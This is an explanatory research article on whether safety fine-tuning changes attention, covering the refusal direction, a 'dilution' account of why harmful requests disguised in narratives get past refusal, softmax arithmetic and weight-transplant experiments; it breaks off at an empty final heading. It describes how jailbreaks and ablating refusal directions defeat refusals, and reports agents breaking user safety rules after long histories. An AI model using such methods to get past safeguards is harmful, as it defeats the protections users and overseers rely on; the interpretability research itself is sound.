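# Does safety fine-tuning work by changing attention? Refused requests, disguised requests and jailbreak defences

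## How attention works and what safety fine-tuning trains

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text (pretraining), then usually to follow instructions, and then to refuse requests that could cause harm. This last stage is safety fine-tuning. The network is called the base model before this stage and the aligned model after it. An aligned model will typically refuse if someone asks it outright how to break into a house, but it may answer if the same request is placed inside other text. Prompts that get past refusal are called jailbreaks.

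One explanation for why models refuse harmful requests but answer disguised ones involves attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of a prompt to another. On this account, safety fine-tuning makes the model give harmful content heavy weight, which leads to refusal. In a disguised request, the surrounding text draws some of that weight away, so the model complies. Whether this is right depends on what "weight" means inside a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and on what the training rewards.

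### One prompt through one block

Software splits a prompt such as "How do I break into a house?" into tokens and adds chat-template tokens, fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

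The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks (GPT-3 has 96), each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP layer. An attention head copies information between positions. From the residual stream at each position it computes a query, a key and a value vector, using three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula for what happens next:

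$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the query, key and value vectors, one row per token. The superscript $T$ turns the rows of $K$ into columns, so $QK^{T}$ is a table with a score for every query against every key. The number $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector, 64 in the original transformer. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by the sum of the row's exponentials. The resulting attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 across the row. Multiplying them by $V$ gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors.

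Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. If the entries of queries and keys vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so vectors with more entries tend to produce scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores leave softmax with extremely small gradients, and training uses gradients to update the model's weights.

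Language models also give zero attention weight to later tokens, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Heads at the word "break", for example, cannot use the words that follow it. The final chat-template token comes after the whole request, so heads at that position can attend to all of it.

A last matrix, $W_O$, converts the weighted average into the head's output. Leaving aside normalisation steps, the output of one head at position $i$ is

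$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Every head in the block adds its output to the residual stream. The MLP layer then reads the updated vector at each position separately, multiplies it by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. It cannot see other positions. If an MLP layer at the end of the prompt responds to "break into", some attention head has already carried that information there. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

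### Where a head reads and what it copies

In an attention head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the attention weights, which set how much the head draws from each token, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from those tokens. Elhage and colleagues call these pairs the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit, and stress that the choice of source token is "completely separable" from the information that the head reads and writes.

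Training could make an attention head contribute to refusal without changing its attention weights, by changing what the head copies. Attention weights alone can also mislead. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its weight to a chat-template token whose value vector has length 1, and 0.2 to "break", whose value vector has length 10. Their contributions have lengths 0.8 and 2, so "break" contributes more despite its smaller weight. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that researchers generally regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations of a model's behaviour, and describe alternatives that measure the weighted vectors themselves. A fall in the weight on harmful words is therefore weak evidence that the head passes on less information about them.

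### What the training rewards

Supervised safety tuning shows the model harmful prompts paired with refusals and trains it to reproduce the refusals. For a prompt $x$ and a refusal $r$, it minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_{t+1}\mid x, r_{\le t})$$

which is small when the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives high probability to each word of the refusal in turn.

Preference training works from comparisons between better and worse responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model, fitted to human preferences, scores what the language model writes. Training raises the score but penalises departure from the starting model. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.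 Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It compares a refusal $r$ directly with a harmful answer $h$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid x)}{p_0(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(h\mid x)}{p_0(h\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting model and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful answer. The starting model is often one that already follows instructions, as in the experiments of Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*

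These objectives all score text, and none has a term for attention weights, so gradient descent will change whichever parameters make the refusal more likely. Any rise in attention to harmful words would be a by-product, and only measurement can show whether it happens.

The refusals that training rewards mostly begin with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two aligned models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They also tested the base models, with and without the opening of a refusal already written into the reply. Base Llama-2-7B produced harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions, but for only 2.1% when its reply already began "I apologize, but I cannot". For base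 Gemma-7B, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both base models had already learned from pretraining how to continue a refusal, but they lacked the tendency to start one. Qi and colleagues also found that aligned and base models differ most in their predictions for the first few tokens of a reply.

Part of the reason is that people who write example refusals for the training data refuse at the start, not halfway through a harmful answer. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that the penalty for moving away from the starting model favours small changes, and that changing the opening words affects everything after them.

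Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the effect to the gradients. When a model already gives the correct next token a probability near 1, adjusting the parameters barely improves the loss, so the gradient is close to zero. The later words of a refusal are roughly this predictable before fine-tuning starts, so the model learns mostly from the first few. Their proof assumes near-certainty, and real text doesn't quite meet that assumption. They count a probability of around 0.5 for the exact token as high, because a refusal can continue in many equivalent ways, and they present their measurements as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

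Other training designs spread the change differently. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request before a decision token, and it differs from the unaligned model throughout that assessment.

### The refusal direction

Because the opening words matter so much, researchers often examine the residual stream just before the model produces them, at the chat-template tokens that follow the request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran aligned models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the residual-stream vectors for each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

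$$r^{(l)}_i=\mu^{(l)}_i-\nu^{(l)}_i$$

where $\mu^{(l)}_i$ is the mean vector for harmful instructions at layer $l$ and template position $i$, and $\nu^{(l)}_i$ the mean for harmless ones. Each layer and position yields a candidate, and they kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal and the least on other behaviour.

The subtraction alone can't show whether the difference reflects harm, refusal or both, because aligned models refuse nearly all plainly harmful prompts and answer nearly all harmless ones. The evidence for calling it a refusal direction comes from interventions. Across 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction from the residual stream sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga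 could be dangerous.

Describing refusal with a single direction is probably a simplification. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, use one direction as a first-order description and allow that several together may describe refusal better. Post-training also changes the direction relative to the base model, according to work reviewed in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026).

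### Three claims in one sentence

"Safety fine-tuning shifts attention, and a disguise shifts it back" runs together three claims that need separate tests:

- The parameter claim: training changes the attention matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$.
- The computed-attention claim: on the same harmful prompt, heads in the aligned model put more weight on the harmful words than the same heads do in the base model.
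- The reversal claim: surrounding text undoes that difference, and the model answers for this reason.

Safety fine-tuning can change an attention head's parameters without changing the attention that head computes, if it alters only what the head copies. It can also change the computed attention without changing any attention parameters, because queries and keys come from the residual stream, which MLP layers write to. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

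Suppose fine-tuning changes a single MLP layer, which now adds an extra vector $\delta_i$ at each position $i$. In the next block, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ (before division by $\sqrt{d}$) goes from $x_iW_QW_K^{T}x_j^{T}$ to

$$(x_i+\delta_i)\,W_QW_K^{T}\,(x_j+\delta_j)^{T}$$

The matrices stay the same, but the scores and attention weights generally change. Only the heads in the first block are unaffected, because no MLP layer comes before them.

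The reversal claim depends on the computed-attention claim but needs further evidence. An attention head's weights sum to 1, so added text can reduce the share on the harmful words in any model, whether or not it has had safety training. A drop in an aligned model might therefore have nothing to do with what training changed. Testing the claim requires comparing models with and without safety training on the same request in plain and disguised form, and then showing that the drop in attention causes the model to answer.

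### Kinds of evidence

Correlational evidence often comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using a model's internal vectors. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 18 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version. Probes on attention outputs separated the prompts better than probes on MLP outputs in all 36 models. However, post-training did not systematically improve the separation. The information was already present in the base models, so the result does not show that safety fine-tuning works by changing attention. A successful probe also shows only that a vector contains information, not that the model uses it to refuse.

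Ablation tests more directly whether a model uses a component. Researchers remove the component's output, or replace it with an average or with its output on another prompt, and check whether refusal changes. Ferrando and colleagues warn that a zeroed or noisy output can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use, and that later components sometimes compensate for the loss, which hides the missing part's importance. Even if an ablation breaks refusal, a real disguise may work differently. Yin and colleagues found that suppressing a few heads was enough to make models answer requests they normally refuse, but they describe this as a sufficient pathway and "not necessarily the only pathway".

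Researchers can also replace activations to trace how an effect travels through a network. When Weng and colleagues altered attention outputs early in the network, the model's tendency to refuse changed. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that change, considerably more than restoring later attention outputs did. So at least part of attention's influence on refusal passes through MLP layers.

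The computed-attention claim can be tested in a similar way. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports such a test for cues that bias a model's answers, though not for refusal. The experimenters ran identical prompts through two training checkpoints of the same model, then forced one to use the other's attention weights. Swapping the weights in a middle band of layers scored 0.61 to 0.73 on the paper's measures of transferred behaviour, while swapping them in ten control sets that avoided the layers of interest scored between −0.29 and 0.14. A test of the attention explanation of refusal needs this kind of swap because it isolates attention weights from every other difference between the checkpoints.

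Transplanting weights between models can test the parameter claim. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied either all the attention matrices or all the MLP matrices from an aligned model into its base model, then counted refusals on prompts that the aligned model refuses and the base model answers. One of their two base models had already been fine-tuned for reasoning. With that model, the MLP transplant restored refusals on 27 of 30 prompts from one benchmark, and the attention transplant on 10. Jain and colleagues used a related method, adding larger or smaller multiples of the weight change from safety fine-tuning, but they analysed only MLP layers, so their results don't show how much the attention parameters contribute.

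A transplant shows which parameters can carry refusal into another network. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that finding some refusal behaviour in particular components does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter. Transplants also do not settle the claim about computed attention. The attention transplant moves all four matrices together, so it cannot separate the effect of which tokens the heads attend to from the effect of what they copy. The MLP transplant may restore refusal partly by changing the attention weights in later blocks. Holding those weights at their base-model values while running the transplanted MLP layers would show how much of the recovered refusal depends on that change.

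## The dilution hypothesis and its arithmetic

The dilution hypothesis, from *Hide Your Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is a proposed mechanism for the claimed reversal. The paper suggests that RLHF trains a model to give high attention to the value vectors that trigger the opening words of a refusal. An attention head's weights sum to 1, so any weight that surrounding text gains must come from other tokens. If enough of it comes from the tokens that trigger the refusal, the trigger weakens and the model answers.

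Their paper describes an attack that got four chat models to answer an average of 63% of the harmful requests tried. They measured only how often the models answered, and did not record attention weights or compare any model before and after safety fine-tuning. The result therefore gives no direct evidence that safety fine-tuning raises attention to harmful content, or that surrounding text lowers it again. Most other explanations of jailbreaks would also predict that some disguises work.

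### What softmax does to one token

The claim about softmax is easier to check, because it is algebra. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt gives one request token the score $s$ and each of $n$ surrounding tokens the score $b$. The weight on the request token is

$$a=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n\,e^{b}}=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-(s-b)}}$$

where the second form comes from dividing top and bottom by $e^{s}$. The weight depends only on the number of surrounding tokens and on the gap $s-b$ between the two scores.

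If a request token scores 4 and ten other tokens score 1 each, the exponential of its score is 54.6 and theirs add up to 27.2, so it gets 54.6/81.8, or 0.67, of the weight. With fifty other tokens instead of ten, its weight falls to 0.29, although its score has not changed. If the head scores the request token 7 instead of 4, the token gets 0.89 of the weight among the same fifty. The table extends the example to longer texts.

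| Gap between request token and other tokens | 10 other tokens | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

Dilution depends heavily on how much higher a head scores the request than other text. The request token drops to half the weight when $n=e^{s-b}$, which is about 20 tokens for a gap of 3, 400 for a gap of 6 and 8,100 for a gap of 9. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that to keep a fixed share of its weight on chosen tokens, a head needs a gap that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Each tenfold increase in surrounding text raises the required gap by 2.3. The same paper analyses a replacement for softmax that gives exactly zero weight to tokens scoring far enough below the best ones. With that function, adding low-scoring text doesn't reduce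 the request's weight, so dilution is a property of softmax and not of attention in general.

Real requests have more than one token. If $k$ request tokens all have the same score, their combined weight is

$$\frac{1}{1+(n/k)\,e^{-(s-b)}}$$

and what counts is the ratio of surrounding tokens to request tokens. A long prompt does not dilute a request that is equally long.

Surrounding tokens also differ in score, and a high-scoring token takes much more weight from the request than a low-scoring one. In the first example, adding a single token that scores 4 lowers the request token's weight from 0.67 to 0.40, and it would take about twenty more tokens scoring 1 to do the same. Wang and colleagues rely on this difference when they argue that arbitrary text may take too little weight from the trigger. Their version of the hypothesis therefore depends more on high-scoring tokens than on the amount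 of text.

### How sharp real heads are

If scores stay within fixed limits, dilution is unavoidable in a long enough text. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that no token's weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, where $n$ is now the total number of tokens and $\delta$ is the spread between the highest and lowest scores. They also showed that scores do stay within fixed limits in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, so every softmax head that attends to the whole text must spread its weight thinly once there are enough tokens.

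It can take a very large number of tokens to dilute a head's attention. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of computer code to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the spread in every head. It averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, close to the larger gap in the worked example. At a spread of 5.69, a head can give a single token at most about 7% of its weight in a text of that length, though ten equally high-scoring tokens could together hold 43%. The widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, which could let a head keep half its weight on one token among 2.6 million others. These are best cases because they assume that the favoured tokens have the highest score and all the others have the lowest. But they show that heads within one model can differ greatly in how easily text dilutes them, so an average over heads is a poor guide to the few that may matter for refusal.

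The worked example also holds every score fixed while the text grows, but in a real model the scores change. Added text can change the query at the end of the prompt. If it comes before the request, it can also change the request's keys, because earlier layers mix it into the residual stream at the request's positions. Either change could widen or narrow the gap.

In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that break a safety rule the user gave much earlier, such as a requirement to ask for approval before deleting emails. Attention to the rule must fall, or at least cannot rise, if two conditions hold as the text grows: the exponentials of the rule's scores do not increase in total, and those of all the other tokens do not decrease. Shen and colleagues point out that normalisation guarantees neither condition, so whether attention falls in practice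 has to be measured. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured it in six safety classifiers and found that attention to unsafe text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew from about 250 words to 32,000. That drop is much smaller than the growth in length, so the heads must have favoured the unsafe text over the filler.

### From a smaller weight to a lost refusal

Shen and colleagues add that "attention is not itself compliance", and they need a further assumption to get from lower attention to a higher risk of breaking the rule. The dilution hypothesis needs one too, because a head's output also depends on value vectors. Let $u$ be how far the vector copied from the request token points along the refusal direction, and $w$ the average for the surrounding tokens. The head's push towards refusal is then

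$$a\,u+(1-a)\,w$$

If the surrounding tokens contribute nothing ($w=0$), the push towards refusal falls in proportion to the attention weight, from $0.67u$ to $0.29u$ in the worked example. If they push towards refusal half as strongly as the request does, the total falls only from about $0.84u$ to $0.65u$. If they push against refusal half as strongly, it falls from about $0.5u$ to slightly below zero. The attention weights are the same in all three cases, so a disguise could work mainly through what heads copy from the surrounding text, with the fall in attention to the request only part of the cause.

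Earlier work on other transformers shows that a token's attention weight can differ greatly from its contribution. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found that in BERT, a language model from 2018, separator tokens and punctuation received very large attention weights but contributed little because their transformed value vectors were short. For one separator token, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69. Conversely, tokens with little attention weight can have very long value vectors, according to *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021).

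Refusal also doesn't depend on a single head. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the components that turn sensitive content into refusal, using both politically censored topics and harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B, a head in the middle of the network attended to the sensitive words, and later heads strengthened its signal. Removing the middle head weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads tested. This favours the dilution hypothesis, since a loss of attention at one head could spread through the rest of the network. But the later heads attended mostly to formatting and position tokens, so surrounding text could not weaken them directly by drawing their attention away from harmful words. MLP layers supplied about 23% of the direct contribution to refusal. In Phi-4-mini, the model still refused all 30 test prompts after the corresponding trigger head was removed.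 Removing 26 heads across many layers reduced refusals to 18.

The compensation that complicates ablation studies could also help preserve refusal when a request is disguised. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues observed compensation between layers during factual recall in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it for individual heads in several model families, though the repair is incomplete. Neither paper studied refusal. Compensation may also help less against a disguise than against an ablation, because added text affects many heads at once, including those that would compensate.

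The broader claim that attention matters to refusal has better support. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) separates the refusal direction in four models into contributions from each layer. Attention layers supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, while the MLP contributions were more spread out and sometimes pushed against refusal. If text weakens the attention layers' contribution, it weakens the main signal that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

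Disguises also work on models that have no softmax attention. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention weights that must sum to 1 and instead carries information forward in a running state that it updates at each token. The model answered 10.5% of plain harmful requests, and removing its refusal direction raised this to 41.5%, so its internal mechanism for refusing is broadly similar to that of transformers. Three kinds of disguise raised attack success to between 81.5% and 98.0%. Softmax dilution can't explain those failures. It might still explain failures in transformers, and a running state can lose information in its own way, but a single explanation for both kinds of model would be simpler.

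A further difficulty is that the model has to read the request to answer it. Softmax applies both to the heads that read the request for its content and to the heads that feed refusal, so surrounding text can dilute attention in both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this text can distract a model into a reply that misses the request. For the model to stop refusing and still give a relevant answer, the heads that feed refusal would have to lose more of their attention to the request than the heads that support the answer. This is arithmetically possible. Among fifty surrounding tokens, a head with a gap of 3 keeps 0.29 of its weight on the request token, and a head with a gap of 6 keeps 0.89. But the hypothesis works only if refusal depends on the less selective heads, and Wang and colleagues give no evidence that it does.

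### What the hypothesis predicts

In its plainest form, the dilution hypothesis makes three predictions that experiments can check:

- Safety fine-tuning changes the attention parameters that matter to refusal.
- Irrelevant text works about as well as chosen text of the same length.
- Restoring attention to the request restores refusal.

The prediction about parameters already looks doubtful, since Zong and colleagues found that transplanted MLP weights carry far more refusal than transplanted attention weights. Even if that prediction fails, the hypothesis could still hold, because changes in MLP layers can alter the attention that later heads compute. The closest test of computed attention comes from Chen and colleagues, who took six classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe and compared them with the models they were built from. At 32,000 words, the heads that attended most to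 unsafe text were largely the same before and after training, but each classifier's most selective heads gave that text 1.8 to 5.3 times as much weight as the original model's did. Training had strengthened existing heads, as the hypothesis would predict for an aligned chat model. However, learning to label text is a different task from learning to refuse, and the comparison doesn't show which parameters caused the change.

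The evidence on irrelevant text is split. Chen and colleagues tested 15 classifiers on unsafe passages surrounded by Wikipedia extracts, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the passage. Averaged across the classifiers, random extracts lowered detection by 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points more than related ones, depending on length. Length alone mattered less than proportion, as the formula implies. As inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, detection fell by 51 points when the added text was harmless and by 18 points when it was copies of the unsafe passage. Shen and colleagues found something similar in agents. When the user didn't repeat the safety rule, GPT-5.5 broke it and completed the task in 1.0% of cases after a short history and in 12.4% after about 6,000 tokens of unrelated conversation.

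Wang and colleagues found the reverse in chat models, where text on unrelated subjects was far less effective. That counts against plain dilution, but it fits their version, in which the surrounding text has to compete for attention. It also fits an explanation in which attention plays no special part and the text changes how the model interprets the request. The result is harder to interpret because they counted a reply as a success only if it addressed the harmful request, so a model that stopped refusing but wrote about the unrelated subject would count as a failure. Classifiers don't have this problem because they output only a verdict. Counting refusals separately from irrelevant replies, with texts of equal length, would show whether chosen text is better at preventing refusal or only better at keeping the model on the subject.

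Restoring attention to the unsafe text is the most direct of the three tests, and its results also come from classifiers. Chen and colleagues took long inputs on which six classifiers caught 47.8% of unsafe passages. They selected the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured unsafe text, multiplied the weight those heads gave to it, and rescaled the weights to sum to 1. Detection rose by 1.5 percentage points when they doubled the weight and by 6.4 points when they multiplied it by eight. The same change in randomly chosen heads did not help. So attention to the unsafe text does affect the verdict, but hiding the harmless text altogether raised detection by 22.5 points, about three and a half times the gain from the eightfold increase. Some of the difference may come from heads they left unchanged or from earlier positions in the text, since they adjusted attention only at the position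 used for classification. The rest would have to come from something other than lost attention, such as what the heads copy from the harmless text.

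## Which weights safety fine-tuning changes

The dilution hypothesis predicts that safety fine-tuning changes the attention matrices that matter to refusal. Researchers can check this by transplanting weights between models, or by subtracting a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and studying the difference. They have learned in more detail what fine-tuning does from subtraction, but mainly for MLP layers.

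### An artificial language with harmful requests

Jain and colleagues created an artificial language in which they could control exactly what counted as harmful. They treat an instruction such as "design a bike" as an operator (the task, "design") applied to an operand (the thing, "bike"). Whether a request is harmful depends on both parts. Designing a bomb is harmful, but designing a bike or recounting the history of bombs is not.

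In the artificial language, each prompt has two task tokens, which act as operators, and 15 to 25 text tokens, which act as the operand. A task token stands for a fixed rule that replaces every symbol in the text with another symbol. A small grammar generates the text, and Jain and colleagues split it into two halves. Of the ten task tokens used in safety training, eight were safe and two unsafe with text from one half, while two were safe and eight unsafe with text from the other. A model therefore has to combine the task with the text to recognise unsafe prompts reliably.

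Refusal needs attention to combine the task with the text, but a model also has to combine them to carry out an instruction. Much of that attention should therefore exist before safety training, which leaves less for the training to add.

Jain and colleagues trained a transformer with about three million parameters and six blocks to follow these instructions. They then applied supervised safety tuning, DPO or unlearning, which rewards the refusal and penalises the harmful answer. To refuse, the model repeated a "null" token in place of the answer. After DPO at the higher of two learning rates, it refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts and still followed 98.6% of safe ones.

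Safety training also separated the MLP activations for safe and unsafe prompts into distinct clusters, mostly in the deeper layers, and stronger training methods pushed the clusters further apart. The unsafe cluster became stretched along a single direction, which accounted for about 62% of its total spread (measured by singular values), compared with 12% for the leading direction of the safe cluster. This direction resembles the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in full-sized chat models.

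### What the weight change responds to and what it adds

To find out what produced the clusters, Jain and colleagues examined the first matrix of the MLP layers in the last two blocks. They subtracted the matrix of the instruction-tuned model, $W_{IT}$, from that of the safety-tuned model, $W_{ST}$:

$$\Delta W=W_{ST}-W_{IT}$$

For an input vector $a$, the layer used to compute $W_{IT}\,a$ and now computes $W_{IT}\,a+\Delta W a$. A singular value decomposition splits the added part into simple terms:

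$$\Delta W a=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^{T}a)\,u_i$$

Each term takes the input's component along a direction $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$ and adds that much of an output direction $u_i$. The $v_i$ therefore determine which inputs the change affects.

The output directions of the weight change were nearly orthogonal to everything the old matrix could produce. When the change is active, it adds a signal that the old layer could not have generated, which moves the affected inputs to a different region of activation space. Part of this orthogonality follows from the matrix's shape. The matrix maps 192 numbers to 768, so its outputs span at most a quarter of the available dimensions, and even a random direction would have about 87% of its length outside that span. A model given further instruction training without safety data is a more informative comparison, and its weight change had a clearly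 smaller component outside the span of the old outputs.

Jain and colleagues computed $\sigma_i v_i^{T}a$ for the leading terms to measure how strongly the input directions responded to each prompt. The values were close to zero on safe prompts and much larger on unsafe ones. In effect, safety training had added a component to the MLP layer that does almost nothing except on unsafe prompts.

They then tested whether this component causes refusal, by replacing the trained weights with

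$$W_{IT}+\alpha\,\Delta W$$

The matrix is the instruction-tuned one at $\alpha=0$ and the safety-tuned one at $\alpha=1$. Raising $\alpha$ increased the distance between the clusters and strengthened refusal of unsafe prompts, with little effect on safe ones. Values above 1, which extend the change beyond what training produced, made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe prompts. That model had the weakest safety training.

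This is good evidence that the MLP change matters. However, the vector $a$ comes from the last text token, so the layer still relies on attention heads for information about the task and the earlier text.

### How attacks avoid the change

Jain and colleagues also built artificial versions of several jailbreaks. One kind paired an unsafe task with a safe one, another mixed safe and unsafe text, and a third used task tokens that were absent from the safety training data but meant the same as tokens in it. The third kind resembles a real request in a language that the safety data does not cover. Against the DPO model, these attacks succeeded in 31.5%, 97.2% and 96.1% of cases, respectively. Against the supervised model at the same learning rate, they succeeded in 88.1%, 100% and 100%.

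Successful attacks produced activations much closer to those of safe prompts, and $\Delta W$ barely responded to them. So the added component mostly wasn't triggered, rather than being triggered and then failing.

The attack with unfamiliar task tokens swaps one token for another with the same meaning and adds no text, so it doesn't fit the dilution hypothesis, in which surrounding text reduces the unsafe content in $a$. The attack more likely works because safety training never taught the MLP layers to respond to that form of the request. Dilution could still contribute where safe and unsafe content compete, but the experiment did not record attention weights.

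The resemblance to safe prompts is also partly a selection effect. Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, and near the end of the network, any prompt the model is about to answer should somewhat resemble other prompts it answers. They found that attacks with higher success rates resembled safe prompts more closely, which fits their explanation, but an attack that interfered with refusal at any earlier step could produce the same resemblance in the last two blocks.

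Jain and colleagues repeated some of the measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe English instructions with a similar structure. The chat models separated the two kinds of instruction in their deeper layers, and the change in MLP weights again lay largely outside the space of the original weights' outputs. But here they compared chat models with pretrained models, so the weight difference also includes everything the models learned about following instructions. Some of its orientation may therefore have nothing to do with safety.

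### Transplanting aligned weights

Zong and colleagues use transplants to compare attention and MLP weights directly. Their first pair of models is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and RealSafe-R1-7B, the same model after safety training on about 15,000 harmful queries and jailbreak prompts. The second pair is Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-tuned model derived from its instruction-following variant, so the difference between those two may again come partly from instruction training.

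For each transplant, they read every reply and counted explicit refusals. The benchmarks are collections of harmful requests.

| Model pair | Benchmark | Prompts | Refusals with aligned MLP weights | Refusals with aligned attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based | TwinPrompt | 30 | 19 | 5 |
| Qwen-based | SGXSTest | 30 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen-based | AdvBench | 30 | 27 | 10 |
| Qwen-based | Larger set | 100 | 61 | 8 |
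| Llama | TwinPrompt | 30 | 21 | 5 |
| Llama | SGXSTest | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama | AdvBench | 30 | 17 | 0 |

The MLP weights did better than the attention weights in every comparison, but they also led to more over-refusal. On 100 harmless prompts, the Qwen-based model refused 33 with aligned MLP weights and 2 with aligned attention weights. In this pair, the MLP weights seem to account for much of the tendency to refuse, including where refusal is a mistake.

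Zong and colleagues kept only harmful prompts that separated the aligned model from the base model, and they filtered the harmless prompts in a similar way. This makes any transfer of refusal easy to see, but 61% and 33% are not estimates of how often such a model would refuse in ordinary use. The models in both pairs have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and only the Qwen-based pair went through the larger test.

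The comparison is also complicated by size. In the Qwen-based models, the MLP matrices contain about seven times as many parameters as the attention matrices, so the MLP matrices of four layers are about as large as the attention matrices of all 28. When Zong and colleagues transplanted MLP matrices four layers at a time, each group restored between 4 and 13 refusals on the larger set, while transplanting all the attention matrices restored 8. Attention may therefore contribute about as much to refusal per parameter as the MLP layers do.

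Some of the 8 refusals credited to attention may be noise. The models' output is partly random, so even an unmodified base model might refuse a few of these prompts if run again. Transplanting both kinds of matrix in five consecutive layers also gave 8 refusals, whether the layers came from the start, middle or end of the network. The 61 refusals with the full set of MLP weights are far too many to be noise.

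The third group of MLP layers, layers 8 to 11, was the most effective and restored 13 refusals. In a search that added one group at a time and kept whichever helped most, this group came first in all six combinations of model pair and benchmark. Adding more groups sometimes reduced the number of restored refusals. On the larger set, six of the seven groups restored 64 refusals and all seven restored 61. With the Llama pair on SGXSTest, six groups restored 8 refusals and all eight restored 4.

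These reversals probably occur because the layers in each hybrid were not trained together. Aligned layers receive input from base layers and send output to other base layers, which may not respond to it as aligned layers would. This matters particularly for the attention transplant, because its MLP layers all come from the base model, and Weng and colleagues found that part of attention's influence on refusal passes through later MLP layers. The aligned heads could be sending a useful signal that these MLP layers don't turn into a refusal. So the low count shows that the attention changes are not sufficient by themselves, but they might still contribute in the complete aligned model.

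### Restoring the old attention weights

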